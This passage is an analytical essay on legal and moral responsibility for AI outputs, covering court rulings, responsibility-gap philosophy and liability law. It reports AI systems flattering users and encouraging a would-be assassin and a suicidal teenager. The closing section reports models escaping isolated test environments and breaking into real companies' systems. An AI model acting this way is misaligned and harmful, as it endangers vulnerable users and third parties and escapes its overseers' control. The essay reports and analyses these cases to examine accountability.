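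The Munich Regional Court gave much fuller reasons in a judgment about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates in response to searches. In January 2026, a search combined the name of a publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered that the company was indeed known for dubious business practices, and linked it to firms accused of luring people into subscriptions. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the first source cited in the overview was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

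Google argued that the overviews visibly summarize other people's websites, that it had not adopted their content and that sensible users know they should check the links. In its judgment of May 28, LG München I (2026) rejected all of this. It found that the overviews answered in their own words and structure and, above all, contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the algorithms. The publishers also couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the claims, so they would have had little protection if Google were not responsible. As in *Moffatt*, the court did not accept the defense that users could check the information elsewhere.

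The judges could have ruled more narrowly by relying on Google's failure to act after a warning. The publishers had complained to Google on February 2, and a similar overview still appeared on February 10. The judges left open whether a company has to check an overview before anyone complains. The order is preliminary, and Google planned to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

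German judges interpret a statement as a reasonable reader would, so Google's intent did not affect what the overviews meant. The lack of intent even counted against Google. The court gave the overviews' opinions less protection as free speech because they came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. A company that offers a machine's statements to the public can reasonably be held responsible for them even if it never believed them, though it may seem unfair to treat the words as Google's when assigning responsibility but not when deciding how far to protect them as speech.

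Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) doubts whether a natural-language summary should automatically count as the search engine's own statement, since search engines have always processed other people's content automatically. This is a good objection if the summary is faithful, but a much weaker one if the summary makes an accusation that appears in none of the sources. Google says its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), but no linked page contained the connection to the other firms.

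On June 1, days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries. According to Grünecker, the court held that users understand them as summaries of other websites and that the operator merely provides the technical framework. The two rulings may be compatible, because the Munich court emphasized invented claims, while the Berlin case depended on whether the summaries were the operator's own commercial communication. The Berlin ruling is harder to reconcile with *Getty*, where Smith applied a similar trademark test and found that Stability had done more than provide technical conditions. The courts may have differed because people read a search summary as a report of what others have written, while a watermark in a generated picture has no apparent speaker other than the model's developer.

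### A price of 10 bitcoin

Courts deciding whether to enforce a mistaken contract often need to know whether one side was aware of the other's mistake. This is hard to determine when two programs make the deal. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court looked instead at what the programmer knew.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut off its supply of outside prices, and its platform automatically made some customers buy ether at whatever price was available. Some of them bought from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

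Quoine argued that the contracts were void because nobody would knowingly pay such a price and B2C2 must have realized this. The majority replied that B2C2's program was deterministic (it always produced the same output from the same input) and had no knowledge of its own. They therefore considered what its programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. Boonen had chosen the fallback price as a precaution and had not foreseen that buyers would accept it only because of a mistake, so Quoine lost.

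This method works because Boonen chose the number 10, and the judges could examine why. If B2C2 had used a trained model, there might have been no such number to choose. Its developers could truthfully say they had never thought about that price or the circumstances that produced it. They would then lack the knowledge needed to cancel a trade, and a firm could keep more of its windfalls by understanding its model less.

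Boonen's knowledge was relevant because he had written the rule, not because the program would follow it every time. Determinism doesn't really separate the two cases. In the Suno judgment, LG München I explained that the neural networks themselves are deterministic, and that chance can enter only afterwards, for example when the system chooses the next token from the calculated probabilities. A developer can remove that chance by always selecting the most probable token, but still won't know what the model will do.

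Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, suggested a better test for trained models. He would have judged the trades by what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. The UN's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national laws, takes a similar approach. Under it, one party can't rely on an action by the other party's automated system if the other party could not reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

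Suppose a shop's sales model offers a $900 laptop for $9, and a customer's purchasing model buys it. Under *Quoine*, the sale would probably stand, because the purchasing model's developers had never thought about this laptop. Under the UN rule, it probably would not, because the customer should realize that the shop didn't expect to sell at that price. A price of $700 would look like an ordinary discount, and the shop would have to honor it.

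The weakness of this approach is uncertainty, because judges may disagree about how strange a price has to be, and automated markets depend on traders knowing that their trades are final. But judges can at least apply the test without pretending that a developer had thoughts about a price nobody chose.

### Whose intent matters

The courts in these cases looked at different facts about the company, most of which have little to do with what anyone intended.

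| What the court looked at | Where | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | *Getty*, *GEMA v OpenAI* | None about the output |
| Control of the system | *Getty*, Munich ruling on AI Overviews | None about the output |
| Adopting the output as one's own | Hamburg order on Grok, Munich ruling on AI Overviews | None; outward appearance matters |
| Volitional conduct | US copyright cases | None, but the company must make the copy itself |
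| Fault | *Moffatt*, *Walters* | Carelessness; for a public figure, knowledge or recklessness |
| Programmer's knowledge | *Quoine* | Knowledge of the other side's mistake |

None of these tests requires a company to have intended the particular output. Intent becomes essential if the studios have to prove that Midjourney deliberately promoted infringement by its users. Otherwise, a developer that did not want the output has a defense only where the law requires fault or knowledge, and even then a court may find that it was careless.

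A test based only on the choice of training data would be too broad, because it would make the developer responsible even for outputs that a user had gone to great lengths to obtain. Considering the developer's control as well would narrow the test somewhat, since a company can do little about a model that someone has downloaded and retrained. Asking whether the developer adopted the output as its own works well for false statements but poorly for watermarks, because Stability never presented the watermarks as its own message.

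The user's intent can matter more than the developer's. In *Getty*, Smith suggested that people may see responsibility for a picture differently if the user deliberately sought it. Getty's lawyers had accepted that users who prompt the model for sexual images of children commit the offense, and that Stability does not. But the user's intent isn't always decisive. GEMA's staff tried up to 176 times to get Suno to copy the songs, and Suno was still held responsible for the melodies.

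## Does learning leave harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed?

A court can order a company to pay for an output that nobody there wanted, but blaming someone for it is harder to justify. Most people think it unfair to blame someone for an event they could neither foresee nor prevent. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines will cause more and more harm of this kind. A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame although nobody meets the conditions for it.

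Nobody is to blame for a landslide, but philosophers don't usually call that a responsibility gap. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) suggests that there is a gap if a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, but a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. He admits that this test would also count some of the harm that animals do.

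### Matthias's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine lack this knowledge and control over some of what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot bear the blame.
4. So for some of the harm that learning machines do, it is fair to blame nobody.

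The first premise is the control condition, the principle that people are responsible only for what they could sufficiently foresee and influence. Matthias spends most of his paper on the second premise and hardly discusses the third.

He argues that with ordinary products, the instructions determine who is in control. The manufacturer describes what the product will do, and anyone who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down its owner's house, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode.

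No manufacturer can write such a description for a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines elevators in an office tower that constantly adjust to the traffic. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait. Elevators that learn by trial and error have to make some errors to improve.

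Matthias describes programmers losing control in stages. At first they wrote every instruction, so every error was theirs and they could find and fix it. With expert systems, which draw conclusions from written facts and rules, programmers no longer determined the order in which the program used the rules, but they could still read and correct the rules themselves. A neural network has no written rules to read, so its makers can find out what it has learned only by testing it. If it also learns while in use, the test results soon go out of date.

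Genetic algorithms start with random candidate solutions, then discard the worst and recombine the best over many generations. In genetic programming the candidates are themselves programs, so no person writes the program that is finally selected. Finally, autonomous agents act where their makers can't see them, and the makers may not learn of a fault until much later. Matthias writes that by this stage the programmer has gone from coder to "creator of software organisms".

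Today's chat models only partly fit this story. Their weights usually stay the same from release until the company replaces them, so a developer, unlike the elevator company, can test exactly the model people will use. But no set of tests covers everything users might type, and developers sometimes fail to test for a risk they know about, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. An AI agent that works for hours on a customer's computer is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

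### Sparrow's robot war crime

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a hypothetical case in which a robot aircraft bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The robot knows what it is doing and has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime.

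Sparrow considers three parties who might be blamed, starting with the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the robot could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, an autonomous robot can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged, and he thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commanding officer accepted a risk, much like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that shells may land off target. But artillery doesn't choose its targets, and the more the robot chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

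The last candidate for blame is the robot itself. Sparrow argues that nobody can be responsible unless they can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind people could take seriously. A machine capable of such suffering would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a human soldier. He compares the robots of the foreseeable future to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them. Since a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such robots would be unethical.

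The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the claim that punishing the robot makes no sense. But even if the robot deserved some blame, the people who built and deployed it wouldn't necessarily deserve any less. The more serious limit on Sparrow's argument is how much he assumes about the robot. He accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon may be enough like artillery for the officer to be responsible, so his argument applies to fewer machines than Matthias's.

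### Foreseeing the kind of failure

People can know that something will happen without knowing when or to whom. The elevator company can't predict which passengers will have a long wait, but it knows that some will, and it chose to sell elevators that learn. Many philosophers accept "tracing", which means holding people responsible for an outcome they couldn't control because it resulted from an earlier choice they could control. On this view, a drunk driver who can't brake in time is responsible for the crash because they could have left the car at home.

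Matthias anticipated this objection in his notes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". He also considers the statistic that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance, but replies that it doesn't guarantee against errors. He is right, but people can be at fault for harm that wasn't certain to happen, just as someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a busy road is to blame if one hits a car, even if most of them miss.

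A better reply is that releasing the machine may have been the right decision. Matthias describes a system that checks patients for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. When a false alarm harms a healthy patient, the harm results from that choice, even though the choice was a good one.

It is then doubtful whether the false alarm calls for blame at all. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp conclude in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. Either nobody is to blame for the harm, or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. They see the real problem as a control gap, which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. Veluwenkamp later argued in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) that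 the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

This answer works well for elevators and cancer tests but is less satisfying for Sparrow's bombing, because killing surrendering soldiers looks like a crime even if everyone who built and deployed the robot acted reasonably. The disagreement is about whether there can be a wrong without a wrongdoer. If the robot isn't a moral agent, it seems more accurate to call the deaths a terrible accident than a crime that nobody committed. Sparrow makes this hard to accept by giving his robot human motives, such as revenge for its "robot comrades".

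Blaming a company for releasing a model doesn't settle which people in the company to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that its behavior is too unpredictable. They are less sure about the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

### Control over a risk

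Himmelreich denies that commanders lack control over autonomous weapons. In his version of the case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets.

Himmelreich's definition of control is demanding. People control an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if they gave the order and wouldn't happen if they didn't. The commander didn't control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because in a similar situation the drone might have bombed someone else or nobody. But the commander controlled a broader outcome, which Himmelreich describes as "some targets are bombed or no targets are bombed".

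Taken literally, that description is true whatever anyone does. Himmelreich explains in a note that the outcome also includes deploying the drone, so the commander really controls whether to create the risk. One of his examples suggests that this control can be enough for blame. A killer has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. He can't control which one dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

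The killer has bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds a better comparison for a well-meaning commander. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head of the team has to answer for taking the risk, but deserves blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless.

On this view the commander is responsible for the risk and not strictly for the deaths. Another commander who took the same risk and was lucky would be just as responsible. Relatives of the dead soldiers may find that hard to accept, but it follows from refusing to blame people for luck.

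Developers often control the risk more fully than a commander does, because they choose the training and the tests as well as whether to release the model. But Himmelreich's definition fits them badly when competitors offer similar models. If one company holds back its model, users may get the same dangerous advice from a competitor's, so the harm doesn't depend on the first company's decision. Himmelreich avoids this problem by assuming that no two commanders are in charge of the same thing. Since "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse, the problem is probably a flaw in the definition rather than a defense for developers.

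### Accepting responsibility without fault

Even if nobody is at fault, someone could volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. This would answer Sparrow's complaint that blaming the officer is unfair, because the officer would have agreed to it. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make the officer guilty, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence for theft isn't guilty of the theft.

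Kiener (2022) assumes that gaps exist and asks whether people can close them at will. He rejects the blank check but argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm, even after it has happened. This is more plausible, because promising an explanation creates a duty to give one, whereas promising to be guilty doesn't make anyone guilty. Goetze (2022) proposes that developers are vicariously responsible for their systems because of what he calls "moral entanglement". Parents who apologize for a window their child broke take responsibility in a similar way.

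This shows that someone may still have a duty to explain the harm, apologize and try to prevent it from happening again, even when blame would be unfair. OpenAI did much of that for the goblin habit, which it had trained unknowingly. None of this refutes the control condition, which is about blame.

### Would a gap be so bad?

Some philosophers think Matthias exaggerated the problem. Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new kinds of machines. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer argued in 2017 that AI has not fundamentally changed how people assign responsibility.

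Königs (2022) argues in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* that such gaps, even if they exist, need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this makes no sense, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" must be troubled by a responsibility gap. Champagne's objection is mostly about vocabulary, since Königs could say "harm without blame" instead, and people would still need to explain what is bad about it.

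Santoni de Sio and Mecacci offer several explanations of why responsibility gaps matter. Developers who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to be compensated, and angry people may look for a scapegoat. These are good reasons to worry about common gaps, but a rare gap would do little damage of this kind.

Simpson and Müller, as discussed by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, make the best case for tolerating some gaps. Society accepts that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, provided the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if failures are as rare as is technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers broadly know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but that people disagree about what it means for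 AI. Letting technical experts decide what is feasible would also let them judge when their own profession is at fault.

Danaher goes further and argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome. Sometimes every option is morally bad, and whoever chooses has to live with it. Letting a machine choose could spare people that burden. This might be kind to a doctor with one ventilator and two patients, but it would also appeal to people who ought to feel the burden. Filler (2026) says in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgment.

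### Four gaps instead of one

The gap discussed so far is a gap in blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a culpability gap and distinguish from three others. Learning is only one possible cause of these gaps, since bureaucracies and corporations can produce them without any AI.

| Gap | What is missing | How AI can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because of intention, knowledge or control | Nobody could predict or prevent a crash |
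| Moral accountability | People able to explain their own reasons and actions to others | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis to a patient |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain their decisions to the public | Decisions shift to technical staff and private contractors, whom the public can't easily question |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Engineers think only about technical benefits |

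Suppose a city buys a model that flags suspicious benefit claims, and it wrongly stops payments to a woman because she has two surnames. This case has all four gaps: nobody foresaw the mistake, the caseworker can't tell her why it happened, the city can't justify the decision because the supplier keeps the model secret, and the supplier's engineers never thought that preventing such mistakes was their job.

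The supplier could add a tool that explains each decision. The caseworker could then tell her about the surnames, which would help close the gap in moral accountability. But explaining a decision afterwards doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen it, so there may still be nobody to blame. And if only the caseworker sees the explanation, the city has still not answered to the public.

Alternatively, the city could compensate everyone whose payments it wrongly stops, whether or not anyone was at fault. The woman would get her money but no explanation, and a rich supplier might find it cheaper to pay than to fix the model. Teaching the engineers to look for unfair mistakes would help future claimants and make it fairer to blame the engineers next time, but it would not explain this decision to her.

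Blame doesn't always require an explanation of the model's behavior, either. If the supplier's managers knew that the model's decisions were unpredictable and sold it to the city anyway, they may be to blame even if no one ever works out why it penalized two surnames.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that sufficiently autonomous AI makes it impossible to assign responsibility properly. They consider groups of people and AI agents that influence one another, and they divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. The shares have to satisfy four axioms:

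1. **Attributability.** Only those who made a causal difference to the outcome get a share.
2. **Foreseeability bound.** Nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that person or agent knew and did.
3. **Non-vacuity.** At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. **Completeness.** The shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops in which people and AI agents react to each other. For each AI agent in such a loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how much of the information in its beliefs is independent of the supervisor's. The smallest of these products is Λ, and n is the number of people and agents in the smallest loop. No division of responsibility satisfies all four axioms if

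$$\Lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

In their proof, Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no share can be larger than that. The n shares can therefore add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ is above the threshold. Nobody outside the loop can take the rest, because they are assumed to have no effect on these outcomes.

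For example, suppose a human trader works in a loop with two trading models. 90% of the time, each model acts in ways the trader would not approve, and 80% of the information in its beliefs is independent of the trader's beliefs. Λ is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above the threshold of about 0.67 for three members. Each member can bear at most 0.28 of the responsibility for a loss, so together they can bear at most 0.84, and at least 0.16 cannot be assigned to anyone.

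Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples are also invented. They include a hospital system at 0.175, far below the threshold, and a trading system at 0.621, just below it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems and found responsibility left over only in those above the threshold. They acknowledge that this checks their calculations but not whether the model describes real organizations.

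Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would presumably reject completeness, since they think some harm is blameless. Tibebu and Shemtaga reply that requiring the shares to add up only to some smaller number γ raises the threshold to 1 − γ/n but doesn't remove it. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks the shares should add up to zero for a pure accident.

The foreseeability bound is the axiom we have most reason to reject. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing is one in six. If the victim dies, the axiom would limit the man's responsibility for the death to one sixth and leave nobody responsible for the other five sixths, even though no AI is involved. But he knew the odds, and blame requires no more foresight than that. A low probability can make a risk more reasonable to take, but it doesn't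 reduce the responsibility of someone who had no good reason to take it.

The theorem also leaves out developers, the people most relevant here. Whoever trained the two trading models clearly affected the loss, but the proof considers only members of the loop, so it gives developers no share of the responsibility. It understates the problem its axioms create by allowing shares for the models themselves. If machines can't be responsible, the trader is the only candidate, and can never bear the full responsibility unless Λ is zero.

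The proof also seems to contain a mistake. Tibebu and Shemtaga include the overall frequency of an outcome in a formula in their appendix but drop it from the limit they use in the main proof. Someone who knows that frequency may still be able to predict the outcome without knowing anything about an agent's private information. If loops like this one lose money on nine days out of ten, the trader can foresee a loss today with 90% probability, not 28%, even without knowing which trade will go wrong.

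### When the kind of failure is new

Matthias is right that developers can't predict every output, but this excuses them from much less than he thought. When a kind of failure is known, someone decided to accept the risk, and whether that person deserves blame depends on how reasonable the decision was. His argument is much stronger when the kind of failure is new.

Whether a developer can be blamed for not foreseeing a failure depends largely on how broadly the failure is described. Suppose a model learns to recommend a dangerous dose of an obscure herbal supplement. Its developer can truthfully say that nobody foresaw advice about that herb. A critic can reply that everyone knows chatbots give bad medical advice. But knowing only that something may go wrong can't be enough for blame, because the maker of any product knows that.

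A sensible rule is to describe the harm as broadly as possible while still being specific enough for the developer to have known what to test for or guard against. "Something may go wrong" is too broad, but "it may recommend dangerous doses" is specific enough, because testers can ask about a few hundred substances and check the answers, even if they miss this herb. By this rule, the error about the herb is a new instance of a known kind of harm, and the developer is to blame if its testing was careless. If the testing was thorough, the harm is probably bad luck.

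The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had a much better excuse, because they had little reason to test a model trained on insecure code for wider harm. If someone had been hurt, it would have been hard to fairly blame anyone, but developers today would not have the same excuse because the effect is now known.

Some harm therefore probably falls into Matthias's responsibility gap, but a developer is excused for a particular kind of failure only until it learns of the problem or reasonably should have. A developer that could have found the problem with an easy test but chose not to look may not be excused even the first time.

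## Can a developer defend itself by saying the system acted on its own?

People who sue a developer often don't have to show that anyone there deserves blame, so an excuse that works in moral philosophy may fail in court. "The system acted on its own" can mean that the machine caused the harm and the developer didn't, or that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. No developer is known to have won with the first argument, and California has banned it since January 2026. The second can still succeed, depending on the kind of claim.

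### Four routes to liability

| Route | What someone must prove | Does unexpected behavior defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a foreseeable kind of harm | Only if the kind of harm was unforeseeable or the precautions were reasonable |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Usually not, though some rules excuse defects nobody could have discovered |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee or agent in the course of their work | Not by itself, but the wrongdoer must be a legal person |
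| Crimes of intent or knowledge | A guilty state of mind | Usually |

Lawyers divide negligence into duty, breach, causation and harm. Du and Chen's *Audita* (2026), a proposed system for auditing accidents among AI agents, treats the four separately because someone can break a rule without changing the outcome.

The harm must be of a foreseeable kind, even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an unforeseeable explosion that badly burned a boy. Britain's highest court held the Post Office liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A developer is in much the same position if its model causes an ordinary kind of harm in a strange new way.

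Product liability depends on the product, not on how carefully the company behaved. American law recognizes defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. For design, many states consider only foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, so a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the system's behavior. California also lets a plaintiff prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, regardless of what the developer expected.

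Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and trained them well. A delivery company can't avoid liability by saying it never expected its driver to run a red light. If courts treated models as employees, developers could rarely defend themselves by saying that a model's behavior surprised them. But an employer is vicariously liable only for a liability the employee already has, and a model has none because it isn't a legal person. It would also be unclear whose agent the model was. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares an AI agent to a real estate agent acting for a landlord, except that the developer has also set limits on what the AI agent does. The developer is still vicariously liable for its engineers, so a victim can try to show that one of them was careless.

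A developer's surprise at its system's behavior helps it most in criminal law. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and the judge found that this was part of the reason he went ahead. Krook says a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory. But an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime. The law doesn't recognize intent in a chatbot, and a developer that never wanted the chatbot to encourage him lacks that intent too.

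Some crimes require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A company that knew its chatbot encouraged violent users and left it running would have trouble claiming that the next case was unexpected. Krook would go further and create strict liability offenses for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Strict liability seems acceptable for fining a company, but much less so for imprisoning an engineer who had no idea what the model would do.

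### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law's definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. That includes chatbots, self-driving cars and probably many simpler systems. The law refers to harm to a "plaintiff", so it doesn't apply to criminal prosecutions.

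California's legislature barred defendants from arguing that an AI system acted on its own, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had used that argument successfully. It cited Air Canada's claim about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, didn't want to wait decades for courts to settle the matter.

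Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the aim but worried that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records amendments in September 2025 that clarified what defendants can still present. The final law leaves them:

- any other affirmative defense
- evidence about causation
- evidence about foreseeability
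- evidence that other people or companies were partly at fault

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of an herbal supplement, and someone who takes it falls ill. The developer can't defend itself by saying that the chatbot, not the company, gave the advice. It can still argue that the illness had another cause, that careful testing could not have revealed the error, or that the clinic offering the chatbot had switched off a safety filter.

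The argument that AB 316 bans is close to the ones it permits. In negligence cases, an independent and unforeseeable act by someone else can break the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. AB 316 prevents a developer from claiming that its own model's behavior was such an act. But the developer can present the same surprising behavior as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable, and a good lawyer will usually frame the argument that way.

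The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that it doesn't make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. That makes the bill less powerful than its author suggested in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), where she called it a "simple but powerful guardrail".

### The EU's new rules on defective products

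The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does much more to weaken the defense. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, counts software as a product even when people use it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. It applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs those marketed earlier.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behavior causes harm.

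Manufacturers normally have a defense if the defect arose after they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defense when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a heating system learns over the winter to overheat a bedroom and injures someone, its maker can't avoid liability by proving that the system was safe when it was sold. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then markets it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. This would probably include a company that buys a model, retrains it heavily and sells the result.

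The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect was likely, and doesn't have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while it controlled the product, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. A developer that sold a model fine-tuned on insecure code might have used this defense before 2025, when researchers discovered that such training can cause harmful behavior on unrelated tasks, known as emergent misalignment. If the developer could still update the model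 after that, it would probably have lost the defense once the discovery became accessible.

As with blame, much depends on how broadly the failure is described. The overheating of the bedroom may well have been undiscoverable, but it is already well known that learning systems can develop dangerous behavior. The preamble supports the broader reading, but preambles only help courts interpret a directive, and a reading under which the defense never applied would be hard to reconcile with the directive's inclusion of it.

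The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but only for natural persons and not for property or data they use professionally. Matthias's executive, who lost money when a learning elevator caused a missed meeting, would get nothing because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. The preamble also excludes "information" from the definition of a product. A company might therefore argue that its chatbot's bad medical advice is information, and the patient might reply that the chatbot itself is defective software.

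A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims, partly by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and people with purely financial losses still have to rely on national law.

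### Chatbots and design defects in American courts

An American judge drew a similar distinction between a product and its output. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

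Learned behavior doesn't fit neatly into either expression or design. A single sentence from a chatbot looks like expression, but a tendency to agree with distressed users looks much more like design, because it appears in thousands of conversations and the company could reduce it by retraining. Most harmful tendencies seem better described as design, since the company chooses the rewards and tests.

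*Raine v. OpenAI* raises this issue more directly. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued in a California court that August. They claim that GPT-4o was defectively designed, partly because it validated whatever their son said and encouraged him to depend on it. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It blamed misuse of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By then, no court had ruled on whether the model's behavior was a design defect.

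OpenAI's answer did not depend on the model having acted on its own. AB 316 still allows arguments about misuse and causation. A misuse defense would be harder to make under the EU's new directive, which treats children's foreseeable behavior as part of a product's foreseeable use.

### Break-ins during tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth incident, from January. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI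 model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

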